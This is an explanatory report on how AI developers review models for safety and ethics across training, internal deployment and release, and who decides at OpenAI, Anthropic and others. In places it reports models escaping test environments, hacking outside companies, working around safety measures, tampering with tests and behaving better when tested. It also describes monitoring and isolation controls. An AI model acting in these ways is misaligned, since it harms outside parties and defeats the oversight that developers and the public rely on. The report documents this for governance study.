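# Where safety and ethics review sits in the release of AI models

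## How a model reaches release and what is reviewed on the way

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data. The organisation that trains a model and decides whether to release it is its developer; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. Deployers are organisations that use someone else's model in their own product or work. For example, a bank may build a customer-service chatbot on a model from OpenAI, and a hospital may use a model to summarise notes. A model reaches deployers only after a release decision, in which the developer decides to make it available outside the company, fully or to selected users.

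Developers review their models before deciding whether to release them, and increasingly at earlier and later points too. Reviewers check whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, whether it deceives the people it works for, whether it serves some groups worse than others, and whether a planned product suits its purpose. Some of these reviews can stop a release, while others end in a report that nobody has to act on.

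### From training to general release

This section uses the example of an imaginary developer building a language model called Heron. The steps are based on what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their own practice. Other developers may merge or reorder them.

Work on risk can begin before training. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to an international questionnaire, describes an initial assessment in which staff identify hazards and set safety objectives. Heron's researchers then pre-train the model by having it predict text from a huge collection. In post-training, they shape its answers with examples, human ratings and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. OpenAI reported that most of its effective testing and mitigation comes after pre-training, because filtering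 the data cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

The research team runs this stage. Safety staff test intermediate versions of Heron, and security staff control which files and networks it can reach, because a model that can run code may do damage before anyone outside the company has seen it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while engineers strengthened its training and testing environments.

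Once Heron works well enough, the developer's employees start using it to write code and search documents. A developer's own use of its model is called internal deployment, and it often begins before any outside release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese press account of the document, reports that a model moves from one stage to the next only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. Each transition is a review gate, a point that a model may not pass until a named review is complete.

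At OpenAI, an internally deployed model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before deployment, staff therefore test whether the model circumvents security restrictions, and they replay records of past coding sessions to see how it tends to behave, 日本時事新聞 reported. Monitoring can also reveal problems after internal deployment, as when Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had, in rare cases, worked around safety measures.

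Heron now enters its heaviest round of testing. Safety teams run a fixed set of evaluations on a version close to the final one, and red teamers try to make it misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, access to successive versions over several months. Specialist organisations have usually come in later. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, they often tested only the final version, shortly before the public release. Apollo Research is itself such an evaluator and has an interest in wider access.

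Heron's safety staff then write up their results for a group of senior people, who recommend a decision to the executives. The most demanding form of write-up is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases, but in AI they are still mostly a goal. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes them as a standard the company is still working towards.

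A developer can release a model to a limited group first, as with Heron, which goes to a few dozen customers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also went to some customers early, and they ran their own tests on it. Restrictions on some capabilities are meant to last. OpenAI, for example, offers its strongest cyber-defence and life-science capabilities only to experts and researchers it has vetted. According to Anthropic (2026), the large model it released in June 2026 came in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, explains that the next generation's pair also shares one underlying model, and that Fable adds classifiers, separate programs that screen what goes into or comes out of a model. A developer can therefore make a separate release decision for each combination of model, safeguards and users.

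At general release, anyone can sign up for Heron, and deployers begin to build on it. The developer publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, safeguards and known limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is typical and opens with a summary of the evaluations that staff ran before deployment. System cards can exceed 200 pages. From this point, deployers and the public share the residual risk, which is the risk that the developer's safeguards have not removed.

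Review continues after launch. Heron's developer watches for abuse, bans accounts, adjusts its classifiers and eventually trains a successor. Developers tend to give problems found late the quickest fix. When testing of Claude Mythos 5 found problems in some areas of child safety, Anthropic addressed them largely by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation in its app. It left the deeper correction, through training, to future models.

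### What the reviewers examine

Reviews of dangerous capabilities assess what the most malicious users could do with a model. Large developers organise these reviews under a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the developer tests for, what safeguards those risks require and who decides. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks such as a model materially contributing to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model reaches one of the framework's biological thresholds if it can give meaningful help to a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, in creating a known threat. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in September 2026 the company concluded that its model Astra had crossed the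 highest cybersecurity threshold in an older company framework, the first of its models to do so.

Capability tests are most informative with a model's safeguards off, while reviews of misuse safeguards test what an attacker can still get with them on. The first framework from OpenAI (2023), a beta version, made this distinction explicit. Staff were to run the same evaluations on different versions of a model, including one specially tuned for the dangerous task and one with its protections in place. A model may therefore be very capable in biology and still pass if its refusals and the classifiers around it stop attackers from misusing it.

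Alignment assessment covers a case that neither test does, a model that causes trouble without a malicious user. It examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend, including whether it lies about finished work, ignores explicit limits or tries to escape oversight. Anthropic gives alignment assessment a separate chapter from malicious use in a system card, and draws on reports from pilot users and on internal monitoring. The methods also differ. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

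Bias testing measures whether a system treats or serves groups of people differently. A tester might send Heron the same job application under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds and compare the ratings. An ethics review is broader and assesses a model's or product's effects on people and society, including fairness, privacy and suitability for its use. If a deployer wants Heron to rank job applicants and the bias tests find no difference between groups, an ethics reviewer could still object that rejected applicants get no explanation and cannot appeal. A test score cannot settle that objection, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that ethical harm is not easy to quantify and that the company relies on expert judgement.

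In many companies, a safety or preparedness team reviews dangerous capabilities, alignment researchers study the model's behaviour, and a responsible-AI office or the product team handles questions of fairness and ethics. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve companies' frameworks, and only Cohere's and NVIDIA's include discrimination among the risks they address. OpenAI's 2023 framework mentioned work on bias as part of the company's wider approach to safety, but did not include bias in the categories it tracked. OpenAI has since reported that fairness evaluations can inform decisions about deployment. Even so, developers have usually promised in public to hold back a model that crosses a biological threshold until safeguards are ready, while few have made a comparable promise about a poor result on bias.

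### Three questions about a review's position

A review's influence depends on when it happens, whether its conclusion is binding, and whom the reviewers report to, and only a little on what they review.

The timing of a review limits what its findings can change. Before training, Heron's developer can still choose other data or drop the project. A week before launch, it can add a classifier, restrict access or postpone, though postponing is expensive by then. Timing also determines which risks a reviewer can see. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern their models internally. OpenAI began to address this in November 2026, when four outside organisations started assessments inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first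 phase of embedded assessments*).

Many reviews are advisory, meaning that the decision-maker may reject their conclusions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, assesses the residual risk and recommends to the company's leadership whether a model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A reviewer with a veto, by contrast, can stop a release without anyone else's consent. A company can also bind itself through published rules while its reviewers only advise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deployment of a model with "High" capability until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk, though whoever judges what is sufficient keeps much of the power that the rule appears to remove.

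How freely reviewers can criticize a model depends partly on whom they answer to. If Heron's reviewers answer to the manager responsible for its launch date, a negative finding makes trouble for the person who sets their pay. Reviewers who answer to a separate safety executive or to the board can criticize a model more freely. An outside evaluator doesn't answer to a manager at the developer but may depend on the company for access and the next contract.

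Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, give equally capable models the same biology test. Both agree that a score below 50 per cent rules out dangerous ability, and that a higher score calls for further judgement but does not prove the ability is present. Both models score 58 per cent. Alder's policy is to treat the threshold for dangerous ability as crossed unless it can rule that out, and its head of safety can veto a release. She stops the release for six weeks while engineers build a classifier for biology questions. Birch wants direct evidence that the model helps novices before it considers the threshold crossed, and its reviewers can only advise. They recommend waiting for a trial with novices, but the chief executive accepts the remaining risk and launches on schedule.

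Neither company has misread its test. Real frameworks leave similar room for judgment. OpenAI has at times taken Alder's cautious approach when it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, and it generally describes deciding whether a threshold has been reached as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

### A short history

Companies developed their review of AI in the late 2010s, focusing on fairness, privacy and acceptable use. Microsoft set up an internal advisory committee on AI ethics in 2017 and an Office of Responsible AI in 2019. Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Other technology companies also wrote principles and hired ethics teams to advise product groups on applying them, though these teams often lacked the power to stop a launch. In 2019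 researchers at Google proposed the "model card", a short standard document on a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people, which later developed into today's system cards.

Safety frameworks, introduced in 2023, addressed a different concern, severe harm from the most capable models. METR introduced the idea, and the first company policy followed in September. OpenAI's version, which came that December, allowed the company to deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower for risk after mitigation. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve that had done so by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, and nine stated conditions for halting a deployment. Governments then began to make parts of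 this voluntary practice mandatory. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices align with a new Californian law and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

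## When review takes place: before training, before internal use or before release

Before training, reviewers can object to almost any part of the plan, but there is no model to test yet. By the time they have a nearly finished model to test, shortly before launch, its training is over. Developers therefore review at several points. Under the policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, they typically evaluate models during training, before deployment and after it. Release was the main checkpoint for a long time, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic added checks on training and on internal deployment, and both companies postponed training for safety reasons.

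### Why developers moved some review earlier

A review just before release protects the public only if the model can do little harm before then. That is a fair assumption for a model that only answers questions, because few people can use it before release, but not for a model that can run code and use networks, which could act on other people's computers during training or testing. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that AI agents inside a company could sabotage research or copy their own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to outside computers. METR argued that testing before deployment does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. It wanted AI developers to have strong security long before deployment, as laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must.

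In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies in separate tests. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Claude models were running without the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses on public versions. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that such incidents suggest the evaluations developers publish before a release may not represent the conditions in which the models have run. Switching safeguards off makes capability tests more informative, but it also removes protection at the stage when the developer knows least about the model.

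OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as at deployment, "irrespective of deployment plans", for a model at the "Critical" level, one step above "High". In cybersecurity, Critical describes a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level. The company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

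### Before training

Before the imaginary model Heron exists, its reviewers have test results from the previous model, forecasts from smaller training runs and a plan for the new one. They can still change the data, the computing power, the training tasks and the security around the computers. No customer has a launch date yet, so a delay breaks few promises. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing risk work before the final training run, partly because that minimises the burden. However, starting training late delays every later stage while rivals keep training.

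Anthropic accepted such a delay in late 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the reasons given by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company had decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It therefore moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

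Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI progress, estimate a much smaller effect. They calculate that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the figure (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research, so its staff can presumably spend the six weeks on experiments and better methods that will benefit the next model. The estimate covers only the timing of capabilities, but Amodei's main purpose was to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic completes much of that work by January, the delay may be more valuable than the estimate suggests.

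### During training

Staff can test the intermediate versions of a model that a training run produces. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least whenever "effective compute", the computing power used in training adjusted for better methods, had doubled. Reinforcement learning provides further evidence through records of what the model did in practice environments. Suppose these records show that Heron earns high scores on coding tasks by tampering with the tests. Engineers can repair the scoring, remove the faulty tasks and return to a version from before the tampering began. Meanwhile, expensive computers stand idle or do other work, and research that depends on the run has to wait.

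OpenAI described such an interruption in August 2026. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while staff used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It had also stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. Engineers examined each of these workloads before letting it resume. A significant number were still paused in mid-August, and safety and alignment research had priority in the move to more secure environments. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

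OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had focused on internal deployments and the largest training runs and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it produces at each step, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

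Despite these measures, OpenAI disclosed in September that another model had escaped its test environment, and it stopped training for the second time in three months, Gioino reported. The halt began on 20 September and covered training, evaluation and tool use by the company's top models, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report in The Verge. In *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, ai-today.org (2026) reported that OpenAI later described the pause as a competitive disadvantage and proposed that all leading developers adopt shared checks. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before training past agreed limits. The proposal did not specify where the first limit lies or how a company would pass the check.

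#### Safety cases for training

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines under which staff should complete structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻 summarised the procedure in an article by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The safety case has to cover three defences: training that discourages misbehaviour, isolation that contains the model, and monitoring that catches what gets past both. Another employee then looks for weaknesses in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run.

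An approved run can still be paused. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If staff find something that may invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, they are to start a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. At about that time, it dismissed three safety employees over an alleged leak, including a co-leader of the safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the three deny being the source.

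*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as a way to judge whether a system is safe "to deploy in a given context". Applying them to training extends the method beyond that purpose. Engineers who argue that an aircraft is safe have a finished design and know how airlines will use it. A training run keeps changing the model, so its safety case has to cover abilities the model does not have yet. OpenAI acknowledged the related difficulty that each new level of capability brings new complexity.

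The AI Futures Project doubts that such reviews are the best way to slow development. Lifland argues against relying on rules that block a model's training or deployment until its safety measures catch up, and prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Given the state of the science, Lifland expects that disputed judgements about which models to block will be almost impossible to avoid. A cap can be applied without judging whether a particular model is safe. But a company learns nothing from a cap about the model it is training, so caps and reviews could be used together.

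### Before internal deployment

Just before employees start using Heron, reviewers can test a working model and study its training records. They can still send it back for more training without breaking a public promise, or limit which employees use it and which systems it can reach. A delay keeps the developer from using its best tool. This loss is growing, because models do more and more of the research that leads to the next model.

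Under the scheme OpenAI published in November 2026, the main safeguards differ by stage. The company isolates the model during research, relies on alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and adds protection against large-scale misuse during external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reported that training takes place without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a halt, which stops a research model's output within 35 seconds. Isolation this strict cannot continue into internal deployment, because an assistant cut off from the company's files would be of little use. Reviewers therefore need good evidence, before internal deployment, of how the model behaves with real access.

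Fixed tests provide only part of that evidence. A model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, and in its training guidelines OpenAI asks staff to watch for this. OpenAI also simulates deployment. But the most realistic records come from internal use, so the company can collect them only after it has approved the model for that use. This is a reason to widen access in steps, starting with a few employees and limited permissions.

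As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model internally for capabilities research, the work of making later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also outlined a law that would limit how fast AI can improve AI by requiring a longer wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, for models with significantly greater capabilities. The law would also require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying one internally.

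A wait of this kind may slow AI progress more than the longer delay to pretraining, because it recurs with every new model and interrupts the use of one model to speed up work on the next. Lifland reports that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI accelerates its own development, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the median delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it covers every small improvement to a model.

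### Whether to keep the strongest models internal

If release is too dangerous, a developer could keep a model for its own use. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating this in November 2026. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release the strongest unreleased models. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common each view is.

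Keeping a model internal helps prevent misuse, because criminals cannot sign up for it and the developer can monitor everyone who uses it. The public might still benefit, since companies could use the model to offer products for business, science or mathematics without opening it to everyone.

Anthropic rejected the idea that this would be enough. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. An internal model can still deceive its users or attack other systems, and it often has wider access than a customer would give it. Unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, and Mills's sources described the newest ones as difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. METR had also objected in 2025 that a company that develops models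 in secret exposes the public to risks without the public's knowledge or consent.

An internal-only model may also escape the fullest review. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to covered models the company has deployed externally. It extends to internal deployment only "in some cases", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes a similar distinction in the company's 2025 rules, which required safeguards against misuse for external deployment and, probably, safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. If developers stop releasing their strongest models, they will have to rely mostly on review before training and before internal use. The employees who want to stop training altogether apparently doubt that such review would be enough.

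### Just before release

Reviewers have their best evidence in the last weeks before a launch, when the model is almost finished, employees have used it for some time, and red teamers have tried to break it. At that stage, reviewers can still recommend a filter, a warning, tighter limits on access or a postponement, but they can seldom get the model itself changed.

A large model consists of billions of numbers or more, called weights, and a habit such as giving dangerous chemistry advice is usually spread over many of them. Engineers therefore cannot delete it like a faulty line of code. They would have to train the model further, which may change its behaviour elsewhere, so reviewers would have to repeat many of the tests. Adding a classifier or revising the system prompt leaves the weights unchanged and takes much less time, so a developer close to launch will normally choose one of these.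 Anthropic did so with the child-safety problems in Claude Mythos 5.

Safeguards added late work well against some risks. A classifier can block a request for help with a weapon regardless of how the model would have answered. It is less useful against a model that lies about the work it has done, because a false report can look like a true one. A warning in the system card helps only if deployers read it and act on it. A filter offers no protection when the developer runs the model without it, as in the tests that went wrong in 2026.

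Delay is also most visible at this point, because the developer may have announced a date, customers may have made plans and competitors may be about to launch. The schedule can affect the tests. OpenAI executives told employees who had raised security concerns that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Ethics teams face the same difficulty when product managers consult them only after making the main design choices. Developers have occasionally cancelled or restricted a release at this stage, but only after paying for the training.

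### After release and with each update

After release, a developer sees how people actually use a model, including uses that no tester thought of. The developer can still withdraw the model, although deployers may by then have built products on it. A developer that has published the weights cannot recall downloaded copies.

A release review also goes out of date, because developers continue to train their models and connect them to new tools. An update that makes Heron better at long coding tasks may also make it better at breaking into computers. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's 2026 framework commits the company, under EU rules, to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new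 integrations increase the risk. Someone at the company still has to judge whether an update is significant enough to require a revision. Several small updates, none of which seems to justify a new review, could together produce a model quite unlike the one the reviewers approved.

OpenAI has long followed an approach it calls "iterative deployment", in which it releases a model, looks for problems in use and improves its safeguards in response. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for the company's major launches, resigned in autumn 2026 and criticised this approach in The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. Some problems appear only when millions of people use a model,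 and for many of them a quick correction is good enough. If a chatbot flatters its users, its developer can change it the following week. But a developer cannot undo a cyberattack on a hospital, so while a model is still in training, reviewers have to look for the ability to carry one out.

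## Who decides: advisory groups, executives and boards

A safety finding changes a release only if someone with authority acts on it. At most large developers, executives have that authority. The board of directors can overrule them but relies on them for much of what it knows about a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability among the features that developers' policies share, though it describes companies' intentions rather than their conduct. The policies differ mainly in how much of the decision they leave to the chief executive.

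### OpenAI's path from test report to launch

OpenAI describes its procedure in an appendix to the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. If Heron were an OpenAI model, staff would send its test results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group could conclude that Heron has or has not reached a capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.

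For a model over the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the risk that remains. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

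The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. That person can decide without the advisory group's participation, so the group cannot hold up a launch, or "filibuster" in OpenAI's words, by withholding its advice.

Company leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, who has the last word within the group. Members serve for one year and leadership may reappoint them, so a member who often recommends delay could lose the seat at the end of the year. One argument for this arrangement is that the chief executive answers for everything the company does, including the benefits lost when it delays a model. But the group's influence then depends on how hard the chief executive finds it to reject written advice from senior colleagues.

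OpenAI keeps a record of the group's recommendations and reasoning, and employees can request a summary, so an employee could find out that leadership had rejected the group's advice. For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for deploying the model, with redactions where necessary. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so the public might not learn that leadership had rejected it.

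The group has more authority over earlier questions. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm, and decides in unclear cases whether the framework covers a model. For example, if engineers give Heron a new tool and consider the change too small for another review, the group can still require Heron to go through the process again.

Under the 2025 framework, no reviewer below the chief executive can veto a launch, but OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines let the head of safety and the chief scientist each veto a training run.

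#### The 2026 revisions

The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 adds duties but does not change who decides. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it has to write down why and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Two subsidiaries are responsible for compliance, OpenAI OpCo in California and OpenAI Ireland in the European Union, where OpenAI Ireland's board oversees the risks.

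The new framework refers readers to the appendix of the old framework, which OpenAI still treats as the foundation of its approach, for details of who approves a deployment. OpenAI's lawyers manage changes to the new framework and present important ones to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish board "for oversight". That phrase does not clearly give either body a veto over the rules.

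Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one. The old framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The new one mentions the group's advice but does not make the group responsible for those judgements. The critics compare the two texts fairly, but the group has not lost its role, because OpenAI has kept both documents in force.

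The older framework is also outdated because it predates the company's restructuring and does not mention the committee's later power to require safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The same month, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

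### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Above the chief executive is the board, which acts on safety mainly through its Safety and Security Committee. The committee began by making recommendations to the full board and became an independent oversight committee in September 2024. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists four members:

- Zico Kolter, the chair, who directed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
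- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony

Kolter still chaired the committee in September 2026. Company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee, together with the full board, can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

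#### The agreements with the attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could oppose the change because a nonprofit controlled the business. They allowed it after securing 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain lists and assesses one by one.

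The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require the corporation to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release. When the corporation's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

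The agreements also provide for a contractual right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security. This can be much stronger than a power to halt, because the company has to wait for the committee's consent, whereas under a power to halt the launch goes ahead unless the committee notices a problem and acts in time. By September 2026 OpenAI had not published the contract or explained which decisions count as matters of safety and security, so outsiders could not tell whether every major release needs the committee's consent.

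Several other concessions support the committee's work. Its chair may sit only on the nonprofit's board but can observe the corporation's board meetings. The corporation must provide the nonprofit with free staff and resources and publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. OpenAI's leaders must also meet regularly with the attorney general's office. OpenAI made these commitments to state officials, whereas it can rewrite its safety framework on its own.

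#### Doubts about the committee's independence

The two boards have almost the same members. In September 2026 every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the board of the corporation. Those directors therefore supervise a company they also help to run. They have to attend yearly training on their separate duties to the two organisations, but this does not remove the conflict.

The agreements required OpenAI to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026. As of September it had not done so. It had appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are OpenAI customers, but they sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain considers most of the directors entangled with OpenAI's business in some way.

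The committee's members also work part-time, and the critics found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help them oversee the corporation. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked in testimony in 2026 whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers. He said that the corporation "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The critics take this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not regard the nonprofit as an overseer, but an answer to a question about staffing is weak evidence about the committee.

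The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raises the more practical concern that a committee that mainly hears about major launches may learn of decisions about internal evaluations too late to change them. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to an internal evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these events or about earlier failures to contain the models. OpenAI has since given the committee oversight of the investigation.

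Much of this criticism is based on OpenAI's lack of disclosure. The committee may have more help and better information than outsiders know. If so, OpenAI could answer its critics by publishing the contract and describing the committee's staff.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, creates the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee who oversees how the company applies the policy. Under the October 2024 version, staff wrote a report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided together whether the model met the policy's requirements. Before proceeding, they had to share their decision and the reports with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

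Anthropic set up the Trust to keep part of its governance independent of investors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors, a share designed to grow into a majority. Under the 2024 policy, the Trust had no vote on individual models. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, so the chief executive and the officer could not make them alone.

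If the decision is literally joint, either person can block a release. That gives the officer more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only advises. But the officer works for the company, and blocking a release could mean refusing the chief executive. In 2024 the post went to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also Anthropic's chief science officer. A co-founder can probably resist a chief executive more easily than an ordinary employee could, but Kaplan also shared responsibility for the research under review.

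The board received notice of a decision before the company acted on it. Directors could then object or, in an extreme case, replace the chief executive. The Trust's influence was slower still, because it worked through the choice of directors. These arrangements can change a company's direction, but they are less suited to stopping a launch planned for the following week.

Anthropic has revised the policy since 2024, and the division of roles may have changed. In November 2026 Amodei, the chief executive, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also said that the delay to the next model could be extended if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address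 security*). The fact that Amodei made the announcement does not show who first proposed the pause, or whether the board or the Trust had pressed for it.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, when a model reached an alert threshold, the company had to prepare a response plan and have a governance body review and approve it. Examples of such bodies included its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. A council that must approve a plan has more power than one that only advises on it. But the company's own senior staff sit on these councils, and the framework let the company choose which one would handle a case.

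Google DeepMind has since revised the framework. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a fuller risk assessment that ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" in some risk areas.

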